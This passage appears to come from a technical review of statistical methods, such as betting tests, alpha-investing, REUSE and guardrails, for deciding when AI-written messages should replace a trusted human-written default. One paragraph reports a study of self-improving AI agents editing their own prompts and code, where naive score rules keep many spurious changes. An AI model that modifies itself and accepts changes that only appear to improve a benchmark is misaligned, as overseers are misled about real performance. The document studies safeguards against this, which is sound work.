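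Testing by betting also remains valid under adaptive sampling, which distorts an ordinary test. Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026, *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*) prove that an algorithm may use all past results to decide which option to sample next, because each new bet is still fair given those results. Their test combines evidence from all options, so it can show that at least one is effective, but not which one. An operator who wants to promote a particular message has to track wealth separately for each candidate.

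### Spending an error budget on a stream of candidates

A betting test limits the error for one candidate. If the operator keeps adding candidates, false promotions will still accumulate at up to 5% of the ties. Alpha-investing (where "alpha" means the error level, not the tolerance α) addresses this by treating the permitted error as a budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and each promotion adds some back.

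Suppose the target false discovery rate q is 5%, the starting budget is 2.5%, and the operator spends half of that budget on the first test, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on. The first three tests then have significance levels of 1.25%, 0.63% and 0.31%. If the third candidate passes, the operator earns 2.5%, which brings the remaining budget to 2.81%. The schedule then restarts, so the fourth test gets half of that, 1.41%. If none of the first nine candidates passes, the tenth test gets only 0.0024%.

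Promotions can add to the error budget because the false discovery rate measures false promotions as a share of all promotions. One false promotion is half of the total when there are two promotions, but only a tenth when there are ten. Alpha-investing is similar in this way to the cumulative constraint on rewards, where good recommendations allow more exploration later.

#### A bandit for each experiment

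Yang, Ramdas and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for Multi-A(rmed)/B(andit) testing with online FDR control*, combined alpha-investing with bandits. They consider a company that runs one experiment after another, each comparing the default with several alternatives. The null hypothesis for an experiment is that no alternative beats the default by more than a chosen margin. Twenty candidates therefore count as one decision if they are all in the same experiment. With a margin of zero, each experiment works as follows:

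1. The alpha-investing rule sets an error level, based on which earlier experiments led to a promotion.
2. The bandit repeatedly samples the option with the highest average and its most promising rival, which is the one with the highest upper confidence bound among the rest.
3. It stops when the leader's lower bound is above the rival's upper bound, or when the experiment reaches a maximum length.
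4. The operator promotes the leader if it isn't the default and its always-valid p-value is no higher than the error level.

The always-valid p-value is the smallest error level at which the confidence bounds would have shown, at some point so far, that an alternative beats the default by more than the margin. The operator can monitor it continuously because the bounds hold simultaneously at all sample sizes.

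Yang and colleagues prove that, under this procedure, the expected number of false promotions divided by one plus the expected number of all promotions is at most q. This modified false discovery rate is usually close to the ordinary one in a long series. They also give a variant that controls the ordinary rate.

Yang and colleagues tested the framework on simulated ratings based on 30 cartoon caption contests from the *New Yorker*. The best captions in a contest often differed by only about one percentage point in the share of people who found them funny. With the same number of ratings, the bandit identified the best caption more often than equal allocation did. It made almost no false promotions. To test the alpha-investing rule harder, they ran more simulations, replacing the p-values of useless experiments with random numbers, which pass the significance threshold more often. The rule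 still kept false discoveries within the target, while testing every experiment at the full error level exceeded it. A Bonferroni-style correction promoted almost nothing.

The near absence of errors suggests that the bandit's confidence bounds are very cautious. In the running example with a 5% error level, they would need about 137,000 showings of both the default and the 12% candidate before the candidate passed. A betting test at the Bonferroni level, where the wealth has to reach 400, needs about 5,900 on average. The bounds have to work for rewards that vary much more than yes-or-no responses at a 10% rate, while the betting test makes use of most pairs being uninformative.

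#### Adding and removing candidates at any time

In the 2017 framework, one experiment finishes before the next starts. *Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) lets candidates enter and leave a single running experiment, as long as the default stays in it. The operator may use earlier results to decide which candidates to add or drop, and may change the traffic split when a new stage begins but not during a stage. Each candidate has its own betting wealth, which carries over from stage to stage.

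The c-th candidate to enter gets the level

q × γ_c × (number of promotions so far + 1),

where the values γ_c add up to at most 1. Suppose q is 5% and γ_c is 6/(π²c²). The tenth candidate gets a level of 0.03% if there have been no promotions, so its wealth has to reach 3,290. If there have been two promotions, it needs 1,097. In the running example, these thresholds mean an average of about 8,000 or 6,900 showings of each message for a 12% candidate, compared with 3,000 without any correction. Two earlier successes therefore shorten the test by only about 14%.

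Sandoval and colleagues tested the method on data from Upworthy's archive of thousands of headline experiments from 2013 to 2015. They combined each calendar month's experiments into one, with an average of 634 headline and image combinations. The false discovery rate stayed below the 5% target, but was roughly ten times as high without a correction for multiple tests. Over 18 months, the method found about 1,900 real effects, 12% more than a version in which promotions earned nothing. It came within 30% of a comparison method that knew the true effects.

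These results come from a site that tested many headlines and found many real differences. If the default is strong and only one candidate in twenty is better, there are few promotions to replenish the budget, so the levels fall almost as fast as under family-wise control.

#### Waiting instead of deciding

Yao, Sun and Gang (2025), in *Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference*, try to prevent the budget from running out, which is known as alpha-death. Their method, SAVA, lets the operator continue a test or drop it instead of making a final choice. The first k tests each get a level of q/k. Every selection after the first adds q/k to the levels of the next k tests, including any that are already running. A test that seemed inconclusive can therefore pass later because the selection of another candidate raised its level.

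Yao and colleagues tested SAVA on Amazon reviews, using it to identify products with average ratings above or below 3 out of 5. With a target error rate of 20%, it made more selections than three older alpha-investing methods. The setup gave SAVA an advantage, because the older methods had to decide immediately, using only the reviews that had arrived since the previous decision. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that SAVA is notably conservative.

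SAVA is a poor match for an operator who wants to protect a trusted default. Its main version treats the two options in a test symmetrically and assumes that one is better, so it doesn't count replacing a default with an equally good message as an error. Tests between equally good messages produce enough evidence for a selection only by chance, so they take up traffic until the operator drops them. The proof also assumes that data from different tests are independent, which is false when several candidates share a default group, although the method remained reliable in simulations with moderate dependence.

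#### Ranking the candidates by evidence

The e-BH procedure controls the false discovery rate however the candidates' e-values depend on each other, so shared default users are less of a problem for it. It ranks the K candidates by e-value, finds the largest k for which the k-th highest e-value is at least K/(qk), where q is the target false discovery rate, and promotes the top k. With twenty candidates and a target of 5%, promoting one candidate requires an e-value of at least 400, promoting two requires at least 200 each, and promoting five requires at least 80 each.

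*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a sampling rule to this procedure. The rule is similar to Thompson sampling, but it favours candidates whose evidence is growing quickly instead of those with high rewards. It stops sampling a candidate once it passes, so later data cannot reverse the decision. In simulations, the rule needed far fewer samples than equal allocation to find the same share of real effects, and it kept the false discovery rate within the target.

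The thresholds also show why controlling the false discovery rate gains little over a Bonferroni correction when the default is strong and few candidates improve on it. In the running example, only one candidate is a real improvement, so its e-value normally has to reach 400, the same threshold as under Bonferroni. If five of the twenty candidates were real improvements, an e-value of 80 could be enough for each, and testing each would take about a quarter fewer users.

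### When each winner becomes the next baseline

So far, every candidate has competed with the same default. An operator may instead promote a winner, ask the language model for variations on it, and test those against the winner. This changes what counts as a false promotion. Once the 12% message becomes the baseline, the four 10% messages are worse than the baseline instead of tied with it, and each has only about one chance in 50,000 of passing. But new variations on the winner may well be equal to it, so each round can introduce new ties.

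The closest research concerns AI agents that improve themselves by changing their own prompts, tools or code. ZayxShawn compared the betting test with the usual rule of keeping any change that raises the score on a small set of problems, in this case 40. The agents were small language models, and a separate set of 120 problems was used to estimate whether each change was a real improvement. In one experiment, the prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, real improvement. The usual rule kept about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false, while the betting test kept only the one real improvement in each of five runs.

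In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the agents' answers varied randomly. The usual rule made 13 to 21 changes per run, at least 72% of them false, and the weakest agent's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points. The betting test made fewer than one change per run.

ZayxShawn did not correct for the number of candidates and found that a version with such a correction could miss the real improvement entirely. But the planted improvements were large, at 57 to 74 percentage points, so the evidence built up within a few pairs even with λ = 0.5. With a milder handicap worth 18 points, the test produced a gain of 14 points. The guarantee covers each decision separately, and ZayxShawn doesn't claim that it limits errors over a whole run.

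#### Reusing the same test data

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent tests every change on the same benchmark, later candidates are based on earlier results from the same data. They may therefore be good at those particular problems without being better in general. A correction for the number of tests can account for the luck in choosing the best of several candidates and the added chances of error from repeated testing, but the usual corrections assume that candidates can't become fitted to the benchmark in this way.

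A live test on new users mostly avoids this. The operator can write a new reminder after studying every past result, and the next thousand users will still provide independent evidence about it. The problem returns if the operator checks successive candidates on the same log or reuses the same panel of test users.

The method that Sun and colleagues propose, REUSE, tells the part of the system that writes new candidates only which candidate, if any, it promoted. It keeps all scores secret. The next candidates can then depend on the test data only through the list of past decisions, and the number of possible lists is limited. If each round has K candidates and there have been p promotions before round t, the number of possible lists is

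C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ,

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds out of t − 1. REUSE divides its error budget among the comparisons that could arise under all of these lists, including those that never happen. Each comparison in round t gets

δ / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹].

With δ = 5% and eight candidates per round, the allowed error probability per test is 0.16% in the first round. In round 100, after three promotions, it is about 4 in 10¹⁶. The smallest gain a test can reliably detect grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the inverse of this probability. With 10,000 test cases and two systems that get different results on 10% of them, that gain rises from about 1.2 percentage points to 2.7.

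Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on an agent that improved a program for classifying forest types. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposed changes per round. They used a separate set of 50,000 examples to identify false promotions. The table gives results from 30 runs for each test set size.

| Rule | 2,000 cases: promotions per run | 2,000 cases: false in all runs | 2,000 cases: final gain | 10,000 cases: promotions per run | 10,000 cases: false in all runs | 10,000 cases: final gain |
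|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the best of eight if it scores higher | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 points | 14.2 | 71 | 7.2 points |
| 5% error level for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 points | 8.1 | 3 | 7.2 points |
| Bonferroni correction | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 points | 6.5 | 0 | 6.9 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 points | 5.9 | 0 | 7.2 points |

The rule that promoted any apparent improvement eventually performed as well as REUSE, even though nearly a fifth of its promotions were false. False promotions did little lasting damage to performance here, probably because most were close to neutral and later improvements made up for the rest. An operator who cares only about the final response rate could reasonably conclude that strict control isn't worth the trouble. But the difference between 13 promotions and three still matters to an operator who has to review every new text.

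The Bonferroni correction did badly with 2,000 cases because it divides its error budget equally among 1,600 possible comparisons. REUSE concentrates its error budget on the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find. This would be less useful for a strong default, since people have probably already made the large improvements while refining it.

#### A low error rate per update

In *Conservative Meta-Agent Search*, Alzahrani (2026) studied successive promotion in a simulated investment firm. A search method repeatedly proposed changes to a team of AI agents and compared each changed team with the current one by replaying the same market data. It promoted a change only if the estimated improvement, minus a penalty for uncertainty, exceeded a set margin. The target was a false promotion in at most 5% of updates.

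Over 96 simulated streams with 22 updates each, 3.4% of updates were false promotions. The method kept the existing team in 42% of updates, so false promotions made up 5.9% of actual promotions. 11.4% of streams had at least one false promotion. In a rerun where successive updates no longer shared any evaluation data, the rate was 4.8% per update, much closer to the limit.

These figures imply that false promotions were heavily concentrated, with about 72 in about 11 streams, an average of six or seven per affected stream. If they had occurred independently, about 53% of streams would have had at least one. An average over all streams does not show this clustering, which would matter to an operator who runs a separate series of reminders for each region or language.

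Most of the false promotions were improvements too small to exceed the margin. Only 0.4% of updates made the tested measure worse, although 1.2% reduced a broader measure that also included financial risk. Alzahrani doesn't claim a guarantee for a whole stream, and the error levels for 22 updates at 5% each add up to 110%, which is too high to be a useful limit. Limiting the chance of any false promotion in a stream to 5% would require a level of about 0.23% per update. In the running example, this would raise the number of showings of each message from 3,000 to about 6,600. The penalty was adjusted on simulated data and isn't a valid confidence bound, so the low error rate may not carry over to other settings.

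### Choosing an error rate to fit the harm

If the only harm is lost responses, an error level of 5% per decision is probably enough in the running example. Nearly all false promotions are ties, which lose no responses, and a correction for twenty tests would mainly delay the one real improvement. With a betting test, raising the threshold from 20 to 400 adds about 2,900 pairs to the test of the 12% candidate. This loses 58 responses if all users take part in the test. If only a tenth do, the better message reaches everyone else 58,000 users later, and the delay loses about 1,100 responses.

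The false discovery rate is more suitable when each promotion leads to further work and the operator can tolerate wasting some of it. If people review every message that passes the test before it replaces the default, a rate of 20% means that about one review in five is of a message that offers no improvement. That proportion is easy to plan for, and it stays the same whether the operator tests twenty candidates a year or two thousand.

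But the false discovery rate gives every promotion the same weight. An operator could replace a few obviously bad messages and use the error allowance gained from those promotions to test the most important message less strictly. The overall share of false promotions would stay within the target, but the users who depend on that message would have less protection than the target suggests. The same objection applies to a cumulative constraint.

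Family-wise control avoids this because it does not let good promotions offset a bad one, however many there are. It suits a default whose replacement would be hard to reverse, such as a text that has passed a medical or legal review. For an operator with one such default and about twenty candidates a year, it requires roughly twice as many users per test. Controlling the false discovery rate instead would reduce that number only slightly, since a strong default leaves few real improvements to replenish the error budget.

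## What the reward leaves out

Even strict family-wise control only limits how often a message replaces the default without getting more responses. It doesn't establish that more responses are good for the people who respond. All the guarantees so far apply to a reward that the system records, such as a click. To conclude from them that users are protected, an operator has to reason roughly like this:

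1. The method keeps the recorded reward close to what the default would have earned.
2. Options that earn more of this reward also do better on the outcome that matters.
3. Nothing else that matters to users gets worse while the reward stays up.
4. A bad recommendation affects only the visit in which it appears.
5. Users are therefore about as well off as they would be with the default.

The earlier methods establish the first premise if their assumptions hold. The next three premises are claims about people, which reward data alone can't confirm.

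### When the quick signal points the wrong way

A bandit learns from fast feedback, but the outcome that matters may come weeks later, so operators often use a proxy reward. Suppose a reminder asks people to book a check-up. The bandit counts same-day responses, but the operator wants bookings within 30 days.

| | Human-written default | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Users who respond the same day | 10% | 12% |
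| Bookings among those who respond | 30% | 20% |
| Bookings among everyone else | 3% | 3% |
| Bookings among all users | 5.7% | 5.0% |

The candidate message gets 20% more responses than the baseline but about 12% fewer bookings, even though people who respond to either message are far more likely to book. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Because the reward counts responses, the exploration budget grows each time the system shows the candidate, and a valid test will eventually promote it. More data makes this mistake more likely.

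Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, found signs that a short-term reward favored the wrong messages in a push-notification system at a large online marketplace. A test lasting several weeks sent users one of about five messages at random and tracked conversions for 30 days. The system's existing reward was a same-day signal. Users who gave this signal were more likely to convert, but when the researchers ranked the messages, the correlation between the signal and conversions was about −0.8. The messages that did best on the first day tended to convert worst. When the signal was measured over a longer period, the correlation became positive.

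Five messages are very few for such a conclusion. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of −0.8 or lower would still occur about one time in fifteen. The researchers treat the case as an anecdote and rely on simulations for firmer evidence. In one simulation, the proxy and the outcome had a correlation of +0.77 across users and −1.0 across options. Choosing the option with the best proxy score produced 67% less of the real outcome than the best option would have.

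They propose five checks before an operator trusts a proxy:

1. **Direction.** Rank the messages by their average proxy score and by their average outcome. Reject the proxy if the rankings clearly run in opposite directions.
2. **Need for personalization.** Compare a contextual bandit with a single best message and with a bandit that ignores context. A contextual bandit can look good merely because it avoids betting everything on one wrong message.
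3. **Learning speed.** Replay the log step by step to see how fast a bandit would learn from each proxy. Two proxies that favour the same message can differ a lot if one gives a signal at every visit and the other at one visit in ten.
4. **Honest intervals.** Allow for how little of the log a new policy matches, which is about a fifth with five messages.
5. **Time.** Add up the proxy's delay, the time needed to enrol users and the time the outcome takes to develop. More traffic shortens only the enrolment.

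The check on direction can miss a harmful proxy. In a test on a public dataset of forest types, the researchers used a classifier's confidence as the proxy and gave rare types more and more weight. At a moderate setting, following the proxy was 27% less accurate than the best fixed choice, but the correlation across options was still +0.21 and became negative only at stronger settings. The researchers therefore treat passing the check as permission for a live test, not as proof that the proxy works.

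Lee, Dash and colleagues later used a reward chosen this way in a new test with five messages. The one-day signal would again have favoured messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. But the new reward brought no overall business gain. They attribute this to the messages being too similar for the users who produced most conversions. They didn't randomly assign users to the old and new rewards, so we don't know whether the change helped.

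A system can also update its estimates as partial results come in, instead of relying on one fast signal. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports an A/B test of this approach for podcast recommendations. On average, each recommendation of a recently released show led to more listener activity over 60 days, although the system did not recommend such shows more often. It apparently got better at choosing which new shows to recommend.

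An operator with a carefully vetted default could use a fast proxy to guide the bandit but base promotion on the delayed outcome. In the check-up example, detecting a 20% rise in bookings takes about 5,600 showings of each message, compared with 3,000 for a 20% rise in responses, and the last users need another 30 days to book. The extra showings and the wait seem modest for a test of the outcome the operator cares about.

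### Requiring several metrics to pass

Even a good measure of bookings leaves out things such as complaints and unsubscribes, so companies often add further conditions for a launch. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's framework. At its core, at least one success metric must improve significantly, and every guardrail metric must pass a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the metric hasn't worsened by more than a set margin.

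The error level needs to be corrected for the number of success metrics, but not for the number of guardrails. If an improvement in either of two success metrics is enough to promote a candidate, the operator should halve the error level for each, which is a Bonferroni correction. Guardrails don't need this because a candidate must pass all of them. If it worsens one by the full margin, it passes that guardrail at most 5% of the time, so it can't pass all of them more often than that. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example with two success metrics and ten guardrails. Dividing the error level by twelve instead of two would make each success test six times as strict without any benefit.

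Guardrails cause some improvements to be missed. The table shows the chance of promotion for three kinds of candidate in the running example, with 3,000 showings of each message. It assumes that the tests are independent and that a harmless candidate passes each guardrail 90% of the time.

| Guardrails | Same as the default | 12% response rate, harmless | 12% response rate, worsens one metric by the margin |
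|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 72% | 4% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 58% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 28% | 1.5% |

Nearly all the protection comes from the one guardrail that measures the harm. Each additional guardrail blocks ties and real improvements in the same proportion, so the remaining promotions are no more likely to be real improvements. To keep 80% power with ten guardrails, the operator could divide the 20% chance of a miss equally among the eleven tests (the ten guardrails and the response test). The response test alone would then need about 6,800 showings of each message. In practice, metrics are often correlated, which reduces the loss of power.

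Guardrails don't cover harm that nobody thought to measure. Each guardrail also has a margin, so a candidate can make ten metrics slightly worse at once and still have a fair chance of passing.

#### Amazon's constrained Thompson sampling

These rules apply when an experiment ends. Kalagarla, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TSMOO*, build a similar rule into the bandit itself. They work at Amazon, and they describe a process in which a bandit explores many candidates for about two weeks and the best ones then go into an ordinary A/B test for about four. To qualify for launch, a candidate must have at least a 66% probability of a positive effect on every metric, given the data. Each day, the algorithm does the following:

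1. It gives the default a fixed share of traffic, such as 10%, and compares each candidate with the default over the same periods.
2. It updates a probability distribution for each candidate's effect on each metric, then draws a full set of effects a million times.
3. In each draw, it finds the candidates that meet the threshold on every metric and picks the one that is best on the primary metric. If none qualifies, it picks the one whose worst shortfall is smallest.
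4. It sets the next day's traffic according to how often it picked each candidate, and reserves about half of it for alternatives to the first choice.

The algorithm never drops a candidate, so one that starts badly can recover.

Kalagarla and colleagues tested TSMOO by resampling data from the first three days of a large online experiment, with 12 candidates and two revenue metrics. They scaled the results to control how many candidates were winners. After 14 simulated days, each method recommended three candidates, and a run succeeded if at least one of them was a winner. The last column of the table gives the success rate of picking three candidates at random.

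| Scenario | TSMOO | Thompson sampling on one metric | Elimination using both metrics | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One winner, also best on the primary metric | 58–62% | 40–48% | 61–64% | 25% |
| Three winners | 92–94% | 84–90% | 89–94% | 62% |
| One winner, misleading first days | 27–32% | 23% | 17–25% | 25% |
| Three winners, misleading first days | 64–66% | 53–58% | 49–62% | 62% |

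When results were stable and there was only one winner, taking both metrics into account helped a lot. When early reactions were misleading, TSMOO did better than the other two methods but hardly better than chance.

The simulations also included cases where no candidate qualified, which may be common when the default is strong. TSMOO still recommended three candidates, and this counted as a success if they included the leader on the primary metric. Protecting the default in such cases is left to the A/B test that follows.

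The 66% rule is lenient for that purpose. With a flat prior on the effect, a candidate that changes nothing passes on one metric 34% of the time and on two independent metrics about 12% of the time. The second figure is higher if the metrics are closely related, as two revenue measures probably are. An improvement that an ordinary 5% test would detect 80% of the time passes on that metric about 98% of the time. The rule therefore suits a company that loses more by missing improvements than by adopting candidates that are no better, but not one that wants to keep a text its experts have approved.

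### Users who leave

The fourth premise fails if a bad recommendation makes people stop paying attention. In *Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*, Bastani, Harsha and colleagues looked for this effect in an airline's email campaigns. A marketing team had picked the destinations by hand, and all customers got the same ones. The researchers used five campaigns to estimate how relevant each destination was to each of 130,510 customers. Customers were less likely to click in the seventh campaign if the sixth had been irrelevant to them, even after adjusting for the relevance of the seventh.

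The researchers call this evidence suggestive because it is observational. The relevance score could also partly reflect how often a customer clicks in general. Still, the result suggests that a default chosen by people can also drive some users away.

In their model, each customer has a tolerance level. If a recommendation's expected value to the customer is below this level, the customer leaves with probability p and brings no further reward. With p = 10%, about half of customers leave within seven such recommendations, and 90% leave within 22.

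Standard bandits explore too much in this setting. To learn a customer's taste along d dimensions, an algorithm needs reactions to products that differ in d ways. If the customer tolerates fewer than d products, the algorithm must show some intolerable ones, and a standard bandit never stops exploring completely. Bastani and colleagues construct product ranges for which every customer eventually leaves. Always choosing the product that looks best can fail in the same way, because noise in the feedback leads to bad choices. No algorithm can keep everyone, since customers have different tastes and the system doesn't know a new customer's taste. This impossibility result no longer holds if customers who leave come back soon enough.

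The cumulative constraint doesn't prevent losses from users who leave. Suppose the operator sends a reminder every week, and 2% of people turn reminders off after getting a weak message, compared with 0.2% after the default. Each weak message loses 0.02 responses that week and about 0.09 more over the following year, because the people who left would have kept responding to the default. The constraint compares rewards only for users who still get reminders, so it leaves out the larger loss.

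Bastani and colleagues' solution is to restrict the options before the bandit starts. Let Cᵢ be the probability that a new customer tolerates product i, estimated from the tastes of existing customers, and let xᵢ be 1 if the product is in the permitted set and 0 otherwise. An integer program chooses the set that maximizes

C₁x₁ + C₂x₂ + … + Cₙxₙ,

provided that no two products in the set are further apart than a distance γ, measured by their features. An ordinary bandit then chooses within the set. A larger γ makes it more likely that the set contains a customer's favourite product, but also more likely that exploration drives the customer away. The less tolerant customers are, the smaller γ should be.

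In simulations with ten products and up to 100 recommendations per customer, the restriction made little difference at p = 1%. At p = 50%, customers stayed about twice as long as under ordinary Thompson sampling or a greedy rule, and at p = 100% they stayed about four times as long. Frequently updating the permitted set made things worse because noisy feedback kept changing it.

The restriction is designed to favour customers with common tastes. Someone with unusual tastes may never see a suitable product and is likely to leave, so the method increases total engagement by serving some people poorly. Human reviewers who remove off-putting reminders before a test probably have a similar effect, and may also remove a message that a minority would have preferred.

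### Limiting unwanted content

A response rate counts a person who finds a message offensive the same as one who ignores it. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) shows that engagement can also fail to distinguish unwanted content, using data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform where users can flag a video by reporting it or asking not to see more like it. The share of a video that people watched had much the same distribution for flagged and unflagged videos, so a system that maximizes viewing time would not reliably avoid unwanted ones.

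Their method uses conformal risk control, which sets a cut-off from past data so that an average harm stays below a chosen target. The system gives each video a score and recommends only videos that score at least λ. In past data on n users, let R(λ) be the average share of recommended videos that users flagged. The method chooses the lowest cut-off for which

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target.

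The second term allows for the worst case, in which the next user flags everything. With 999 past users and a target of 1%, the flagged share in the past data can be at most 0.9%. The expected share for a new user is then at most 1%, whatever model produced the scores, as long as new users and their recommendations resemble the past data.

Removing videos shortens the list, so De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with videos that the user has already watched for long enough and not flagged. They tested this on data from 5,657 users, with lists of 20 videos. The share of unwanted videos fell by at least the requested amount, and replacing videos preserved ranking quality better than removing them. When they dropped the viewing-time requirement for replacements, the method missed its target. The method could eliminate unwanted videos completely only by removing or replacing every video.

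The bound applies only to the average across users, so a 1% target would still allow one user in a hundred to get a list entirely of unwanted videos. The method also uses a single cut-off for everyone, and people who flag a lot influence it disproportionately.

The reward counts only what people flag, and most people flag little or nothing. About 71% of the sampled Kuaishou users flagged nothing in a month and were left out of the analysis. Among the rest, 60% flagged fewer than one video in a thousand, perhaps because flagging took several taps. The reward also treats a seriously harmful video the same as an irritating one. Finally, the method assumes that what people dislike doesn't change.

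Recommending new items to explore also changes what users see, so past data may no longer represent it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) addresses this by using data from a safe existing policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. The guarantee also covers harms that don't steadily decrease as the policy becomes more cautious. The experiments ranged from question answering to biomolecular engineering, so it is still unclear how well the method would work for recommendations.

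### The harm of exploring too little

All these problems are reasons for caution, but caution also harms authors and users. If a platform recommends only what has already done well, new authors can't find an audience, and users miss things they would have liked. An ordinary A/B test doesn't measure this harm, because both groups of users draw on the same stock of content. If only one group is shown untested videos, its users sit through the bad ones, but the good ones they help to discover can then be recommended to both groups.

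*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested exploration on a large short-video platform at Google by dividing the videos as well as the users between two groups. One group's system reserved places for new and little-watched videos until they had received a set number of positive reactions. After losing their reserved places, 58.5% more videos in this group than in the other got over 1,000 further positive reactions within a week. Over three months, about 50% more videos reached each threshold from 10,000 to 10 million.

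Su and colleagues hid a random share of all videos from some users for four weeks to test whether users benefit from a larger stock of successful videos. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop was larger when more videos were hidden and grew over time. Hiding existing videos differs from adding new ones, though, and the researchers acknowledge that the benefit of a larger stock may level off. In a more direct test, they added uncertainty-based exploration to the ranking system for six weeks. Positive reactions to new videos rose by 1% to 3%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied users also increased.

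*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports later results from Pinterest. It compares users who saw only older content with users who also saw new content but had an equal amount of content removed at random. New content increased the number of successful sessions, and between 2024 and 2025 this gain grew by 24% in North America and 49% elsewhere. The number of successful content providers rose by 99%.

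These figures show that users value new content and that Pinterest got better at finding it, but not how much deliberate exploration is best, because the comparison group got no new content. Many of the improvements came from correcting models that underrated new items, which reduces the need for exploration. Pinterest also stops exploring an item once its upper confidence bound falls below a threshold, and it tested every change against a strict limit on lost engagement.

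More exploration may also stop helping a particular user long before it hurts overall performance. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) criticizes earlier research for assuming that more exploration is desirable until performance falls sharply, and studies when more novelty stops benefiting users.

The case for exploration is strongest on platforms where new material arrives constantly and many authors depend on being found, and an operator with one reminder has less to gain. But a conservative limit can especially disadvantage newcomers. Suppose each of the running example's twenty candidates came from a different author. Under Conservative UCB, each candidate gets about 250 early showings, which would bring the 12% message about 30 responses and a 10% message about 25. That difference is no larger than ordinary chance variation, so the author of the best message would see little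 benefit from those showings.

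## Evidence from live systems with human-written alternatives

How much caution is justified depends on how good the human-written option is and how much worse the candidates are. Simulations have to assume both quantities, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that showed real users both human-written options and alternatives. Few such experiments exist, and most relied on human review and ordinary testing rather than conservative constraints.

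### Meta's promotional messages

The largest test is Meta's, which compared 40 machine-refined emails with ten human-written ones on 5.1 million recipients. To produce the refined emails, Lee and colleagues had a language model write five variants of a human-written email. A ranking model trained on past experiments ranked these, and the language model used the ranking to criticise them and write five more. They repeated this many times and sent the top variant from each run to human reviewers.

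In the first of three batches, every version got an equal share of recipients. Thompson sampling set the shares in the other two. Lee and colleagues describe no conservative constraint and no guaranteed traffic for the human-written versions. The safeguards were human review before launch and smaller shares for weak versions in the later batches.

The best machine-refined version had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human-written one. However, the best human-written version beat 43 of the other 49 versions (34 machine-refined and nine human-written). The first batch was split equally among all 50 versions, so 86% of it received one of those 43. At least half of the machine-refined versions did no better than the average human-written one.

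However, the best human-written version's open rate was only about 2% above the human-written average. The simulated regrets given earlier imply that always sending this version had a regret of about 0.46 per email, in units of the average human-written version's open rate. This gap is also 45.1% of the best human-written version's own rate, so that rate was about 1.02 in the same units. Fifteen other versions fell within this 2% range, so many of the 43 were practically tied with the best human-written one.

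Picking the best of 40 versions inflates its apparent gain, and Lee and colleagues don't describe a correction for this. The inflation should be too small here to explain a 45.1% difference. If the three batches were the same size, each version went to about 34,000 people in the first batch. The luckiest of 40 equally good versions would then appear about 2% better than it is if a fifth of people open the email, or 5% better if one in twenty does.

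Two further experiments had similar results. In a push-notification campaign with 2.7 million recipients, the best of ten machine-refined messages beat the best of three human-written ones by 46.7%. In a second email campaign with 2.1 million recipients, the best of 25 beat the best of seven by 36.2%. For these comparisons, Lee and colleagues used only the first batch, in which all messages got equal shares of traffic, so later changes in those shares couldn't distort the results. But in each experiment the machine messages outnumbered the human-written ones by more than three to one, and we don't know how well the best of 25 or 40 human-written messages would have done.

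The ranking model was poor at predicting how individual emails would perform. Its top-ranked version finished 43rd, and it ranked the eventual winner 19th. None of its top ten beat the best human-written version, though its top 30 included five of the six that did. An operator who tested only the model's top ten to protect users would have found no improvement over the best human-written version.

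The figures on losses from exploration come from the simulation, not the field. In the simulation, even showing 30 machine-refined and ten human-written versions equally often had a regret of 0.442, slightly less than the 0.46 from sending everyone the best human-written version. Uniform exploration would therefore have satisfied a cumulative constraint on average without special protection, because a few very good versions offset the rest. However, it would have violated a strict stagewise constraint for most recipients.

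These results cover only opens and similar signs of engagement. Lee and colleagues don't report conversions, which are noisier and arrive later. They also don't claim that the results apply to smaller advertisers or heavily regulated content, where people are most likely to have vetted the default carefully.

### Tutoring feedback for a million students

*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose options were all written by human experts, whereas in Meta's experiments new messages competed with human-written ones. CK-12, a non-profit organisation, runs online science courses that its staff have refined for more than ten years. When a student answers a practice question wrongly, the system shows one piece of help, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or definitions of key words, before the student tries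 again. Most questions have three to seven pieces of help to choose from.

The experts couldn't easily tell which help would work. For one biology question about membrane proteins, students who got no help answered correctly on the second attempt 31% of the time. A lesson paragraph raised this to 77% and one hint raised it to 69%, but another hint and the definitions each lowered it to about 26%. Students who saw the 69% hint did better in the rest of the session than those who saw the paragraph. Across 1,336 biology questions, help raised the success rate of second attempts by an average of 6.1 percentage points, but many help items did no better than showing nothing.

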